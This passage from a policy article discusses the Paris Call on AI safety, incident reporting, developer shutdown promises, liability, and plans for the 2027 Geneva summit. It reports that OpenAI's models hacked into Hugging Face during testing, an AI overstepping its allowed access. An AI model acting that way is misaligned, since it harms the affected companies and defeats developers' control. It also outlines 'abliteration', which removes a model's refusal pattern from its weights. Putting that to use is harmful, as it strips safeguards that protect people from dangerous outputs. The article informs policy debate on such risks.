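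The versions differ slightly even in how they describe what everyone had agreed on. The list of urgent subjects in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification", meaning checks on whether companies' claims are true, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

### Faster sharing of alerts

The EU learned from a blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face in July, which shows why governments want an alert system. Both companies have signed the Paris Call.

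Under a working reporting system, OpenAI would report the attack to an agreed authority within a fixed time and rate its seriousness on a common scale. That authority would warn other governments and any companies whose computers might be at risk, so they could look for the same attack before it spread.

The signatories have not built this yet. They recognised "the value of strengthening" existing arrangements, including agreement on how to classify incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Companies face no deadline for reporting an incident and no penalty for failing to report one. Governments did commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, which may help in the meantime because employees can report what their company would prefer to hide.

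### Developers' accountability

Developers made their most concrete promise under this heading, committing to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is important because the OpenAI incident began during testing. The promise cannot cover copies of open-weight models on other people's computers.

The signatories also recognised "abliteration", a problem specific to open-weight models. Someone compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and removes it from the model's parameters. The altered model then answers harmful requests that the original would have refused. Developers acknowledged the importance of addressing this risk but did not promise any particular safeguard.

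Policymakers recognised that laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Europe would have to reopen the subject, because the European Commission had dropped its proposal for an AI liability law in February 2025.

The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised. In the EU, that means duties the AI Act already imposes on the companies. In a country without such standards, there may be nothing to comply with.

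Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and also notes the absence of shared limits on risk. This is a serious gap, because two and a half years after ministers in Seoul called for severe-risk thresholds, the signatories in Paris agreed on how to test a model but not on what result should stop a company from releasing it.

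### Brussels' hopes for a global deal

The European Commission wants a broader agreement than the Paris Call. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote in November that the Commission was renewing its push for a global agreement after the American midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had contributed to the result. Von der Leyen said working with Congress would offer a chance to discuss global AI governance, though it would take time. Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

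The elections will probably help the EU less than its officials hope. Congress can hold hearings, attach conditions to spending and pass bills, but the president negotiates with other countries and can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. So until January 2029, a global agreement that includes the United States almost certainly needs Trump's cooperation. If enough Republicans joined the Democrats, the new Congress could still impose stricter domestic rules on American companies, which would give them a reason to prefer common international standards.

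Each of the three routes also has a difficulty. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. The UN includes almost every country, which gives it legitimacy but makes it slow to reach precise agreements. The G20 includes both India and China, and Britain will chair it in 2027. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20. Britain's presidency may be the best opportunity to bring India into the discussions that Macron began without it.

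Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which G20 governments created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Mark Carney chaired for seven years before he became Canada's prime minister. The Financial Stability Board cannot force countries to act, but finance ministries and central banks use it to agree on common standards, many of which members then put into national law. AI regulators would find this harder to copy, because most countries had bank supervisors long before 2009 and many still have nobody who can test an advanced AI model.

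### Trade fairs and soft agreements

Critics say the summits have become a way to sell AI while appearing to govern it. Brookings called the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Nolan described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" and said it disappointed some who had hoped middle-sized powers could find their own path. FPF was more sympathetic but still saw a tension between ambitious declarations and the slower work of building institutions.

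The usual reply is that voluntary agreements come first and laws follow. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, for example, is closely based on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are voluntary. At the Seoul summit, leading companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and the EU later included a similar plan in its code of practice for the most powerful models. Negotiators who begin with voluntary promises can also find out which ones are practical before anyone faces a fine.

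A binding treaty is not always stronger than a non-binding agreement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day, partly because it gives governments a good deal of choice in how they apply it to private companies.

But a non-binding agreement needs some content for lawmakers to copy. The OECD supplied a definition, and the companies at Seoul described a procedure. The New Delhi Declaration contains hardly anything a parliament could enact. The Paris Call offers more, such as shutdown mechanisms and a common way to classify incidents, if its signatories work out the details.

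### Plans for Geneva in 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has chosen two matching priorities: AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and its reliable and responsible development and use. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will be responsible for carrying out these aims. The planned budget is about six million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors will have no influence.

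Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, wants to include developing countries and to connect standard-setting more closely with science and practical uses. He also said that AI governance must be "operational", according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland has not announced any text for governments to sign. If it wants one with practical consequences, the unfinished parts of the Paris Call would be an obvious place to start, and India would have another chance to take part.

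Macron will not be there as president, because his term ends a month before the summit opens.
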